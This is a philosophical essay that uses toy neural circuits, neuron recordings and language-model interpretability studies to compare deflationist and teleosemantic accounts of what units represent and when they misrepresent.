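The unit's output *c* is 1 when both inputs, *x* and *y*, are 1, and otherwise 0. A readout that computes *x* + *y* − 2*c* gives 1 for the tone or the flash alone and 0 for neither or both, as the task requires. The theory proper consists of this function, the weights that implement it and the correlation of *x* with tones and *y* with flashes.

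The obvious gloss is that *c* represents the tone and the flash together, since it comes on when both occur. But the readout subtracts twice the activity of *c* from a sum that would otherwise be too large, so one could equally say that *c* represents a correction to the sum. An engineer who found the same circuit in a calculator would probably call *c* the carry. In binary, 1 + 1 is written 10, and *c* supplies the left digit while *x* + *y* − 2*c* supplies the right.

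As long as the input units work properly, *c* is correct in the same cases under each of these glosses. When *x* misfires, whether *c* is correct can depend on the gloss. Suppose there is a flash but no tone, and *x* comes on anyway. Then *c* comes on too, the readout is 0, and the animal misses its food. If *c* represents the tone and the flash together, both *x* and *c* are wrong. If *c* represents the excess of the sum over one, *c* is correct, because the sum is 2, and only *x* is wrong. People who prefer different glosses will agree about what happened and which unit to repair, and will disagree only about how many errors there were.

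### Two polysemantic units and a false alarm

The last circuit makes an animal flee from smoke. Let *a* be 1 when there is smoke, *b* when there is birdsong and *d* when there is rain. Two units respond to smoke, but each also responds to something unrelated:

*p* = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*q* = max(0, *a* + *d*)

The animal runs whenever the readout *r* is above zero:

*r* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

| Present | *p* | *q* | *r* |
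|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birdsong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoke and birdsong | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Smoke and rain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Birdsong and rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The readout detects smoke every time, but it also responds to birdsong and rain together. This is a crude case of superposition, with three features on two units and a direction for smoke that overlaps the other two. In the tone-and-flash circuit, checking the other unit always resolved an ambiguity. Checking it doesn't help here, because smoke alone and birdsong with rain produce the same pair of activities. No later stage that relies on *p* and *q* could tell them apart, however elaborate.

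How well the circuit serves the animal depends on the environment. If smoke, birdsong and rain each occur independently 5 per cent of the time, about one in 22 of the readout's activations is a false alarm. If each occurs half the time, one in five is. In a place where nothing burns, every activation would come from birdsong with rain. The function, the weights and the units would be the same in all three environments, and the differences would belong to the ecological component of the theory proper.

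The rival glosses of *p* are "smoke", "birdsong" and "smoke or birdsong". For *r*, they are "smoke", "birdsong with rain" and "smoke, or birdsong with rain".

### Which activations count as errors

The table lists the activations above zero that each gloss would count as mistakes.

| Unit | Gloss | Activations that count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| *n*₁ | Tone | Flash without tone |
| *n*₁ | Flash | Tone without flash |
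| *n*₁ | Tone or flash | None |
| *n*₁ | Half the number of stimuli | None |
| *c* | Tone and flash together | None, unless *x* or *y* misfires |
| *c* | Excess of *x* + *y* over one | None, even if *x* or *y* misfires |
| *p* | Smoke | Birdsong without smoke |
| *p* | Birdsong | Smoke without birdsong |
| *p* | Smoke or birdsong | None |
| *r* | Smoke | Birdsong and rain without smoke |
| *r* | Birdsong with rain | Smoke, unless birdsong and rain are both present |
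| *r* | Smoke, or birdsong with rain | None |

Under the disjunctive glosses, activity in *p* never counts as an error while the circuit is working, which is the disjunction problem again. Birdsong is as normal a cause of activity in *p* as smoke is, so one can't dismiss it as an abnormal cause, as one could try to do with the pellet in the frog's case.

The deflationist concludes that the weights, correlations and readouts are facts about the circuit, and that no further fact makes one of these glosses of *p* the true one. Each gloss is compatible with everything in the theory proper, and none lets us predict anything new about the animal. The glosses only add a division of the activations into correct and mistaken, and they differ on which activations count as mistaken.

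This doesn't make the choice of gloss arbitrary. "Tone" would be a bad gloss for *p*, which has no connection with tones. Someone who wants to explain the animal's needless flights has a good reason to gloss *r* as "smoke", because this classifies those flights as mistakes. They have little reason to gloss *p* as "smoke", because *p*'s response to birdsong alone would then count as an error, even though *r* stays at zero and the animal doesn't run.

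As with the frog's cell, realists can point to a case that is an error under all three glosses, in which an electrode raises *p* when there is no smoke, birdsong or rain.

Realists may object more fundamentally that the circuits have no history. I have given them weights and surroundings but no ancestors or training, and on a teleosemantic view *r* could represent smoke because responding to smoke preserved the mechanism. The circuits therefore show that present wiring and correlations leave several contents open, but they can't show that past selection would too.

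Even the numbers in the theory proper are partly a matter of choice. Facchin describes a device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9 and points out that its states map just as well onto presidents of the United States. When it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it can equally be described as taking Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. These circuits could be relabelled in the same way. A deflationist's claim that the weights are facts is easier to defend if "weights" means how strongly one unit's activity affects another's, since any acceptable labelling has to preserve that.

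### A computing job without a content job

Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what a state does inside a system that makes it a representation. The unit *c* does have a job, since without it no weighted sum and threshold could solve the lever task. But its inputs, its threshold and the weight of −2 on its output describe that job completely, and the deflationist holds that no other job is needed. Nothing in the circuit has to respond to the fact that *c* is about a tone and a flash, and Egan thinks that requiring a state's content to explain its role "puts the cart before the horse".

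Ramsey would probably answer that having a job in this sense is far too easy. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine with weighted arms that rise as the engine speeds up and close a valve, slowing the engine. Some philosophers think that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, but Ramsey doesn't. Connectionist models explain cognition by the spread of activity through networks of simple units, and Egan reports that Ramsey also regards the structures in these models as "mere causal relays". The three circuits are tiny connectionist models, so *n*₁, *c* and *p* would presumably count as relays for him too.

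Ramsey requires something more like a map. One of his examples is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder follows a groove of the same shape. The groove counts as a representation because its structure matches the tunnel's and the car uses it to steer. Critics have found this standard too generous as well. Tonneau (2011) says in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book that Egan cites, that by this standard a key represents a lock. None of the three circuits contains anything like the groove, so someone who accepts Ramsey's standard should say that the units in these circuits don't represent.

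Egan's own standard applies to theories. She says a connectionist model posits representations if it treats patterns of activation as causes in the exercise of a cognitive capacity and a gloss assigns them contents. It follows that whether *c* is a representation or only a relay in a given textbook depends on whether that textbook glosses it. This would be absurd if being a representation were a property of the circuit, like having a threshold, but it is less odd given that Egan is asking which theories commit us to representations. She offers no general account of what it is to function as a representation, and she thinks intuitions about governors and toy cars tell us very little about cognition.

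Ramsey maintains that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. The argument might apply to *c* as follows. If neuroscientists who say that *c* represents a tone with a flash mean to report a finding about the unit, the deflationist has misdescribed them. If everything they know about *c* is in the theory proper, they could drop the word "represents" and lose nothing, which is eliminativism. If the facts about the circuit favour one gloss, there is a correct answer, as realists say.

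The eliminativist part of this argument is strong for *c* but weak for *r*. The gloss on *r* lets us say briefly that the animal ran because it mistook birdsong and rain for smoke, and people want to say such things about animals. No ordinary description of the animal's behaviour needs the gloss on *c*, so dropping it loses much less. A deflationist can accept this, because if glosses are there to be useful, some units may not need one. Mixed-selective units in the middle of a circuit are good candidates. Leaving them without a gloss would be a change for neuroscientists who routinely say what single neurons represent.

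### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Real neurons are noisier than these circuits, and researchers have to infer their selectivity from a limited set of stimuli. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The neurons responded to varied, nonlinear mixtures of the things that mattered in the task. The researchers could decode each of those things from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. The dimensionality of the population's activity collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors.

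These findings suit the deflationist quite well. They concern what a readout could extract from the population and how the population's geometry relates to behaviour, and none of them requires attributing content to a single cell. The errors are the monkey's, in a task whose rules the experimenters chose, so researchers can count them without deciding whether any neuron misrepresented anything. The findings are also compatible with realism about populations, and Valerio Mante and colleagues' prefrontal experiment, also from 2013, raises the question of content at that level.

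Fusi and colleagues explain why a brain might mix variables in this way. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, so if each cell served only one task, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. Mixing also lets a readout do more, because the cells' activity patterns can have more dimensions. If two variables have four values each, there are 16 combinations. Cells that each respond to one variable give patterns with at most 7 dimensions, counting one for the baseline, whereas cells that mix the variables nonlinearly can give up to 16.

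The circuit with the conjunctive unit is probably the best guide of the three to these recordings. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear mixed neurons were more common in the prefrontal region than in the parietal one in macaques performing a working memory task. Citing their work, the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that purely linear mixing has been found only marginally. So units like *n*₁ may be rare in the brain, although they make the problem about content easy to see.

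### Words, pictures and context in the human hippocampus

Polysemantic units like *p* might be common in the human hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan, Hayden and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from 498 neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts. Each neuron responded to many words. The researchers measured how far apart in meaning each neuron's most strongly driving nouns were, using the numerical codes that the language model GPT-2 assigns to words. In many neurons, these nouns were further apart than a random selection would be.

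They also found that context changed the neurons' responses. A model predicted the neurons' activity better when the surrounding words could alter a neuron's response to a word's meaning than when they could only raise or lower its activity. About a quarter of the neurons seemed uninformative until the researchers allowed for this interaction.

Whether the words that a neuron responds to most strongly are unrelated depends partly on how one describes them. The researchers' basic model predicts each neuron's activity from 100 coordinates of GPT-2's word codes, and in such a model the prediction increases along a single direction. A neuron with several peaks on a map of words may therefore have one preferred direction in the space of codes. One could gloss it as representing many unrelated things or one quantity that English has no name for. The second gloss would be awkward to use, like "edgedow",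 but the correlations support it just as well.

Yan and Hayden go further and take their results to support superposition in the brain. Superposition is a possible explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out others. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways units could respond to unrelated things without superposition. One is the arrangement in the tone-and-flash circuit, where the features' directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the units.

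Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found much less mixing in a larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, in the hippocampus and three neighbouring regions. On each trial the patients read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then saw two pictures to compare. One neuron fired whenever a picture showed a biscuit, whatever the question. Another fired for every picture, but only if the question had been "Older?".

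Of these neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures and 200 distinguished the questions, but only 73 did both. Just 50 responded to particular combinations, like the neuron that fired for a train when the question was about brightness, though only about 3 would be expected by chance. Because the overlap is small, Bausch and colleagues describe the picture and question neurons as largely separate populations. The two aren't independent, however, since about 12 per cent of the neurons that distinguished pictures also distinguished questions, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

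*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* supports the same conclusion with recordings from patients who learned two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97 per cent didn't change their response with the story. Fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining neurons responded only to a person or place in a particular story.

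Part of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment could detect. Bausch and colleagues used four pictures per session, each chosen because some neuron had responded selectively to it in an earlier screening. A neuron that responds to biscuits and to a dozen things outside the experiment would therefore seem to respond only to biscuits, just as *p* would look like a pure smoke detector to someone who tested it only with smoke and rain. Their results are evidence against widespread mixing of pictures with questions, but they provide little evidence about whether a neuron responds to several unrelated objects.

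The disagreement about context is harder to resolve. Yan and Hayden suggest that showing people isolated concepts favours neurons dedicated to one concept, while natural speech favours polysemantic ones. But context did not affect the neurons in the two-story experiment, even though the stories supplied plenty of it. The term "context" also covers different things across the studies, including a few preceding words, a whole story and a question about a picture, and these could affect neurons differently.

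This dispute is mostly about the theory proper. The researchers disagree about what makes the neurons fire and how often the causes interact, and recordings with more stimuli should help settle it. But even if everyone knew every cause of the biscuit neuron's firing, they could still gloss the neuron as representing biscuits, snacks or a picture the patient has seen before, provided the correlations held. The choice of gloss would change which firings counted as correct and which as mistaken.

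### Shared words in language models

Some apparent polysemanticity in language models comes simply from words having several meanings. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may be responding to the word rather than to two unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose 407 words with several meanings and compared how similar the models' activity was for four kinds of sentence pair.

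| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Most similar | Second most similar |
| Different word | Third most similar | Least similar |

The activity was more similar for a shared word than for a shared meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The effect generally weakened in later layers but never vanished.

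For the unit that responds to "bank", the glosses "loans or rivers" and "the word *bank*" fit the original observations equally well. Unlike the rival glosses of *p*, they suggest different, testable correlations. A unit that responds to the subject of loans should also respond to "lender", whereas a unit that responds to the word "bank" should not. Experiments can therefore rule out a gloss by showing that the correlation behind it doesn't hold, and a deflationist can accept this. But experiments don't settle the choice among glosses whose correlations do hold. Ait Hou and Hwa allow that such a unit probably belongs to a stage at which the model hasn't yet disambiguated the word, so one might also gloss it as "*bank*, meaning still undecided".

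They also replaced the activity of selected neurons in GPT-2 with its average. Doing this to the neurons selective for one of each word's two meanings raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing it to the neurons selective for the other meaning raised perplexity on sentences with that meaning by 0.55. This second result is less impressive, because doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered perplexity on those sentences by 0.64, a larger change.

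Shared words account for more of the polysemanticity by one measure than by another. Among words with several meanings, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that had counted as polysemantic no longer did. They call this a conservative lower bound, but their results still leave most of the polysemantic neurons unexplained.

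The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one feature. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for the words they tested didn't distinguish the words' meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better.

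One feature had the automatically generated label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It responded to 232 of the words regardless of meaning, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and it was active on nearly half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes the form of words. They are right to reject the label, but their replacement isn't much better supported, because a feature that responds alike to "foot", "church" and "kick" doesn't pick out the form of any of them. To find a better gloss, one would first have to know what the inputs that activate the feature have in common and how the model uses its activity.

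## What accounts based on function say about the same units

A deflationist can choose a gloss once they know what drives a unit and what its activity does. Realists who ground content in function also want to know why the unit is there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits the first full formulation of this approach, teleosemantics, to a 1984 book by the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Later versions differ over which functions determine content.

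To apply these accounts to the invented circuits, we have to give the circuits a history. Suppose that the ancestors of the animal that runs from smoke lived where fires were common. Those with units like *p*, *q* and *r* ran when there was smoke, and they survived more often than those without. Running when birdsong and rain occurred together did not help them. Suppose also that the animal in the lever task acquired its conjunctive unit *c* by learning, because the food it earned strengthened the connections that produced its well-timed presses.

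### Millikan and the user of a state

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains Millikan's account with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances, and other bees watch the dance and fly off to forage. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres in the direction of the sun. In the past, flights of this kind helped colonies because there was nectar at that spot, so that is what the dance represents. The method has three steps:

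1. Find the state's *consumer*, meaning the part of the system that uses it.
2. Find what the consumer does in response to this state in particular. Helping the hive to survive is too general, since every dance does that.
3. Find the condition that explains, in the least detail possible, why doing this helped in the past.

Millikan calls the explanation in the third step a *Normal* explanation. She capitalizes the word to warn readers that the condition may be rare. For example, few sperm fertilize an egg, but fertilizing eggs still explains why sperm exist.

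For the smoke circuit, the consumer is the readout *r* together with the legs it drives. When *p* and *q* are both active, the animal runs, and running helped its ancestors because there was a fire nearby. Smoke mattered to those ancestors only as a sign of fire. So the two units together represent fire, whereas deflationists treated "smoke" as a good gloss for *r*. The units misrepresent when birdsong and rain activate them, and also when smoke activates them without a fire.

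On Millikan's method, *p* has no content of its own when its activity is 1. The animal then runs if *q* is active and stays put if it isn't, so no response is specific to *p*, and there is no single condition for success. This agrees with the remark by Fusi and colleagues that a mixed-selective neuron means nothing by itself. But when *p* is at 2, there is always smoke and the animal always runs, so that level of activity could represent fire by itself.

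If we treat *r* alone as the consumer of *p*, and the activity of *r* as the consumer's output, we need to know when that activity is successful to give *p* a content. But *r* is itself one of the states whose content is in question. Shea doubts that a consumer-based account can avoid circularity when the outputs that fix content are themselves representations.

The conjunctive unit is easier in one respect, because *c* always stops the animal from pressing the lever. Holding back was the right response when pressing would have earned no food, so *c* represents something like *pressing won't produce food*. But one could equally bundle *x*, *y* and *c* into a single state that the readout consumes, and then only the bundle has a content. Shea objects to such bundling in a case from the visual system, because it hides the different roles of the parts. Millikan's three steps don't determine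 where the state ends and its consumer begins. Shea and Rosa Cao think a principled boundary is very hard to find in brains, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways.

### Neander and the response of a mechanism

Karen Neander explains a sensory state's content by how the state is produced. The state represents whatever its mechanism has the function of responding to by producing that state. *A Mark of the Mental* restricts the account to sensory and perceptual representations, and its main example is a toad. Certain cells in the toad's visual system fire at moving, wormlike things, and the toad snaps. According to the review *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental*, she argues that the toad's visual states represent something small, dark and moving. One of her principles is that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. This rules out nutritional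 value, because nothing in the toad's eye is sensitive to it.

An example by the philosopher Paul Pietroski separates this approach from Millikan's. Kimus are imaginary creatures that like the red of the setting sun and climb hills to see it. This keeps them away from the snorfs, which hunt in the valleys at dusk. No living kimu has ever reacted to a snorf. The kimu's inner state represents red if content depends on what a mechanism responds to, but it represents the snorf-free direction if content depends on why the resulting behaviour succeeds. Pietroski finds the second answer absurd, while Shea accepts it for creatures this simple and gives little weight to intuitions about them.

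Neander's method gives *c* a clear content, a tone together with a flash, because the unit's function is to respond to that combination. In the smoke circuit, her method favours *smoke* over *fire*, since fire affects the animal's units only through smoke. An animal that ran from smoke without fire would then make no error about the world, just as a frog makes none when it snaps at a dark pellet.

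It is unclear whether *p* misrepresents when birdsong activates it. Selection preserved the mechanism because it responded to smoke, which suggests that *p* has the function of responding to smoke alone. But Neander holds that the frog makes no error about a pellet because nothing in its detector has malfunctioned, and nothing in *p* malfunctions when birdsong activates it either. By that reasoning, *p* represents *smoke or birdsong* and never misrepresents. The frog doesn't help us choose between these answers, because a fly and a pellet activate its cells through the same visible properties, whereas smoke and birdsong share no relevant property.

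Shea objects that contents tied so closely to what a creature can discriminate don't explain its failures well. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark inedible things will go hungry. If its cells represent only *small, dark and moving*, they are correct every time, and their content doesn't help explain why the toad goes hungry. The same objection applies to *smoke or birdsong*. In a wet wood full of birds, the animal would exhaust itself by running even though all its units were correct.

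### Shea and the performance of a task

Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that satisfies two conditions:

- The system produces it *robustly*, in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of different relevant circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's own survival has *stabilized* it, or else somebody designed the system to produce it.

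The first condition could rule out the smoke circuit. Shea doesn't count slightly different temperatures as different inputs to a detector, and slightly different amounts of smoke presumably wouldn't count either. If the circuit only switched running on, it might have no more content than the firing pin of a rifle, which Shea also excludes. So suppose that the animal also finds its way out from different starting points and round different obstacles, which makes escaping fire a task function.

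The next step is to find how the components relate to the world. One thing carries information about another if its state changes the probability of the other's state, and a system can exploit this if the connection holds for the same reason throughout the region where the system operates. Each component carries a lot of this information. Its content is the part that directly explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the components carry out an algorithm that performs the task. Sometimes the useful relation is a structural match rather than a correlation. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that stand for places near each other tend to be active together, and the rat exploits this match when it plans a route.

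On this account, the content of *r* is *fire*, as it was for Millikan. The correlation between *r* and smoke would explain the animal's escape only if we add that smoke comes from fires.

There are two serious candidates for what *p* represents. Suppose again that smoke, birdsong and rain each occur 5 per cent of the time. Activity in *p* then raises the probability of smoke from 5 to about 51 per cent, and activity in both *p* and *q* raises it to about 95 per cent. So one could describe the algorithm as comparing two unreliable fire detectors, with the animal running only if both are active. Alternatively, *p* could represent *smoke or birdsong* and *q* could represent *smoke or rain*, so that the readout finds what the two have in common.

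Some of Shea's principles favour the first description and others favour the second. He says that arbitrary disjunctions rarely figure in good causal explanations, which counts against *smoke or birdsong*. The disjunction's perfect correlation with *p* doesn't help, because he doesn't let a stronger correlation override a weaker one. But he also expects different stages of a process to have different contents, so saying that *p*, *q* and *r* all represent fire, with increasing reliability, may leave out something about how the circuit works.

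Shea offers a fallible test for such cases, based on which correlation would most improve the system's performance if stronger and most harm it if weaker. If *p* stopped responding to birdsong, the false alarms would end, but if it stopped responding to smoke, the animal would stay put when there was only smoke. The test therefore favours fire. This seems the better answer, since requiring two unreliable detectors to agree is a good algorithm. But it means *p* is mistaken whenever a bird sings, even on the many occasions when the animal sensibly stays put.

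Shea's treatment of *c* allows two contents, *tone and flash together* and *pressing won't pay*, without deciding between them. It rules out the third, that *c* represents the excess of *x* + *y* over one, because that content explains the animal's success only with added facts about what *x* and *y* correlate with. Shea accepts the same kind of indeterminacy in one of his own examples, a toy robot that returns to its charging point. One of the robot's internal states can be described equally well as representing the location of a power source or of something worth reaching.

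### When a unit has two users

The birdsong response has been useless so far. A second readout could subtract *q* from *p*, so that it comes on for birdsong when it isn't raining. If birds gather where fruit is ripe, and the animal's ancestors fed well by walking towards the song, then each of the unit's two responses has helped to preserve the unit.

Shea allows one vehicle to have different contents for different users. A chicken that sees a predator gives a call that warns other chickens and also informs the predator that it has lost the advantage of surprise. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that drives the animal forwards also cancels a reflex that would push it back, so the signal instructs one system and informs another. By the same reasoning, *p* would help to represent fire for the readout that controls running and fruit for the readout that controls feeding. Millikan's method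 gives much the same result, since there are now two consumers. Neander's method gives *p* one function of responding to smoke and another of responding to birdsong, but it doesn't determine whether *p* then has one disjunctive content or two simple ones.

A unit that responds to several things doesn't always have several contents. A region of the parietal cortex is active in proportion to the number of items a person has just encountered, whether they are flashes, tones or objects. Shea argues that it simply represents number, rather than numbers of flashes in one context and numbers of tones in another. His reasons are that people can compare the number of tones they heard with the number of objects they saw, and that something else in the brain must keep track of which kind of item it was. With *p*, there is no common property like number. This contrast is useful for sorting the polysemantic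 units that researchers find. Some may carry one abstract content that several users share, and others may carry several contents that share only a vehicle.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each account implies about four awkward situations, using the earlier examples of the circuit with a single readout for running and the lever task.

| Situation | Millikan | Neander | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
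| Birdsong activates *p*, and the animal stays put | No verdict, because *p* has no content alone | Unsettled | *p* is probably mistaken |
| Birdsong with rain makes the animal run | *p* and *q* together are mistaken | Unsettled | Mistaken |
| Smoke without fire makes the animal run | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| *x* misfires at a flash, so *c* comes on and the animal misses its food | *c* is mistaken, if it has a content alone | *c* is mistaken | *c* is mistaken |

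The deflationist left open whether the misfire involved one error or two. The last row shows that it involved two on all three realist accounts, provided that *c* has a content. The philosopher David Papineau complicates this by holding, in the spirit of an early paper by Neander, that a component malfunctions only through its own failings. By that standard *x* malfunctioned and *c* didn't. Shea replies that a component with no fault can still produce a state that misrepresents, because of a fault further upstream or an unhelpful environment.

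The disagreement in the third row is more damaging to realism, because it doesn't come from missing facts about the animal or its ancestors. The field summary on PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* page gives indeterminate functions as the main objection to these accounts and notes that proponents answer it in different ways.

Some realists would drop function from the account. Rupert (2021), in a paper that shares the title of Shea's book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that cognitive science isn't especially concerned with success. It tries to explain why people's behaviour departs from chance, and much of that behaviour is neither a success nor a failure. For example, someone shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it becomes more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Psychologists will explain this with representations, though it is hard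 to say what task the person performed well or badly. Shea could reply that the states involved get their contents from other, more useful work they do. Rupert doubts that this reply works, because Shea counts two states as the same representation only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may process them quite differently in the two cases.

Rupert also doubts that parts of the brain compute definite functions, because the parts interfere with one another and the functions they compute keep shifting. If so, Shea's method would be hardest to apply to heavily mixed units, since one would first have to say which of many overlapping tasks a unit was contributing to.

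### Training as a history of selection

An artificial network has no evolutionary ancestors. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a theory that relies only on evolution will struggle to account for large language models. Training is the obvious substitute for evolution, because it also preserves what worked.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the process with an imaginary network called SmartCredit. Programmers give it the financial history of a past applicant, and it produces a number. They compare this number with the score a human assessor gave the same person, and the program makes small changes to its weights that would have reduced the difference. They repeat this for millions of cases. With different training data, the same initial network might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. So SmartCredit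 has its present weights partly because weights like these produced good credit scores.

Natural selection favours some members of a population over others, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. This difference doesn't matter for Shea, who requires only that an outcome's past effects explain why the system is now disposed to produce it. In his example, a small network learns to sort objects into two boxes. Training replaced the weights that sorted objects wrongly and kept those that sorted them correctly, so correct sorting became a task function. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models also meets the teleosemantic requirement for a selection process.

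Some responses can also survive training without having been selected for. Suppose that engineers train a network to sound an alarm at fires, and that by chance its initial weights connect birdsong to *p*. Birdsong alone leaves the readout at zero, which is the correct output, so training has no error to reduce. If birdsong never coincides with rain in the training data, the connection can survive without ever having helped. Now suppose that a second network is trained both to sound the alarm and to find fruit, and that the same connection survives because it helps with the fruit. The two networks could have the same weights from the inputs to *p*, but only the second has *p* partly because *p* responds to birdsong. To apply Shea's account, an interpretability researcher would therefore need the training record as well as the weights.

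It is also less clear what training a language model selects for. Developers first adjust the model to predict the next piece of text, then usually adjust it to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that neither phase directly rewards the model for representing the world, although they think models do represent it. Shea's preference for direct explanations strengthens the worry. If the task is to predict text, a unit's correlation with the word "smoke" may explain the model's success more directly than its correlation with smoke. Training may well give the unit a function, but the resulting content might be about text.

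### Identical weights reached by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate, called Swampman, talks and behaves as the person would, but has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection, Swampman at first has no thoughts about anything.

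The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained fire alarm. This differs from copying the trained weights onto another computer, because training would still explain why the copy has them.

The deflationist sees no important difference between the trained network and the chance one. In the same building, they compute the same function by the same steps, in surroundings with the same regularities. A gloss that helps us understand one will help us understand the other. When steam sets them both off, the deflationist may say that both made the same mistake, whereas on a teleosemantic account only the trained network did.

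Shea softens this result. He describes a robot that is assembled by an earthquake in an engineer's workshop and happens to keep returning to one spot on the bench. At first it represents nothing. But if that spot has a power source, the robot is soon still running partly because it went there, and its internal states begin to acquire content. Egan calls this a welcome advantage over earlier forms of teleosemantics.

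His argument for denying content at the outset concerns error. He imagines two monkeys that a swamp has just produced. One reaches for grapes and grasps them, while the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right. The second monkey does exactly what it is disposed to do, and neither has yet gained anything from how it reaches, so there is no basis yet for saying, as we would like to, that the second is getting it wrong. Nor can success be whatever a system does reliably, because then a guided missile that always landed a kilometre north of its target would be succeeding. After a few meals, the monkeys differ in a relevant way, because grasping grapes helps explain why the first one is still there and still reaches as it does.

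Shea's remedy works less well for the chance network. If its weights are frozen, as they often are in deployed networks, it doesn't learn from the fires it detects. It isn't an organism, so detecting them doesn't keep it alive in the relevant sense. It could then give correct alarms for years and still have no content. Someone who installed it because they saw that it worked would give it a function, but that function would come from the person's intentions. Shea doesn't offer intentions as a source of original content, since they are already about something.

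Landau and Keren read Shea's answer to Swampman as a sign that language models needn't lack content merely because they didn't evolve. That reading is fair for models that got their weights by training. The deflationist still has a simpler account of the chance network, because all the facts that explain its alarms are present from the first day.

### A user removed or replaced

Suppose a surgeon cuts the connections from *p* and *q* to the readout that makes the animal run. The two units still respond to smoke, but their activity no longer has any effect.

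All three realists can say that the units keep their contents, at least for a time. Neander's account concerns the mechanism that produces the activity, and the surgeon left that mechanism intact. Millikan and Shea rely on past history, and Shea says explicitly that a system can have task functions it can no longer perform. The deflationist has less use for the old gloss, because someone explaining only what the animal does now has no reason to mention these units. The gloss might still help a doctor explain what the animal has lost.

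If the surgeon instead connects *p* and *q* to a readout for fruit, which the animal has never had before, the deflationist may gloss the pattern that birdsong produces as "fruit" on the first morning, since that explains where the animal is heading. For Millikan and Shea, the new connection has no history yet, so the units acquire a content to do with fruit only after walking towards birdsong has fed the animal and learning has strengthened the habit. Shea could hardly name the moment when this happens, but he can say that it comes after the surgery.

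Engineers do something similar when they keep the lower layers of a trained network and train a new output layer for another task. So do researchers when they train a *probe*, a small separate network meant to extract a particular piece of information from a model's activity. A probe attached to *p* and *q* could learn to detect birdsong on dry days. This wouldn't show that a network trained only to detect fires represents birdsong, because the probe would be the first thing to use that information.

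Goldstein and Levinstein raise this problem for Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. Probes classified squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from that activity and compute the board from them. To rule this out, researchers change the activity that the probe relies on and check whether the network's next move changes to suit the altered board. If it does, the network uses the information too. A deflationist will welcome such an experiment because it establishes what the activity causes. Millikan and Shea also need it because, on their accounts, a state that never guided anything has no content.

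### Whether the choice of function depends on interests

The deflationist can accept all the facts about the animal's ancestors and still deny that those facts determine a single content. Egan's complaint that Shea favours the most transparent explanation applies to the smoke circuit too. *Fire* gives the most direct explanation only because we described the task as escaping fire. If we had described it as getting away from smoke, *smoke* would have. The deflationist can also say that the choice of consumer depends on what we are studying, since someone who studies flight will pick a different readout as the user of *p* than someone who studies feeding.

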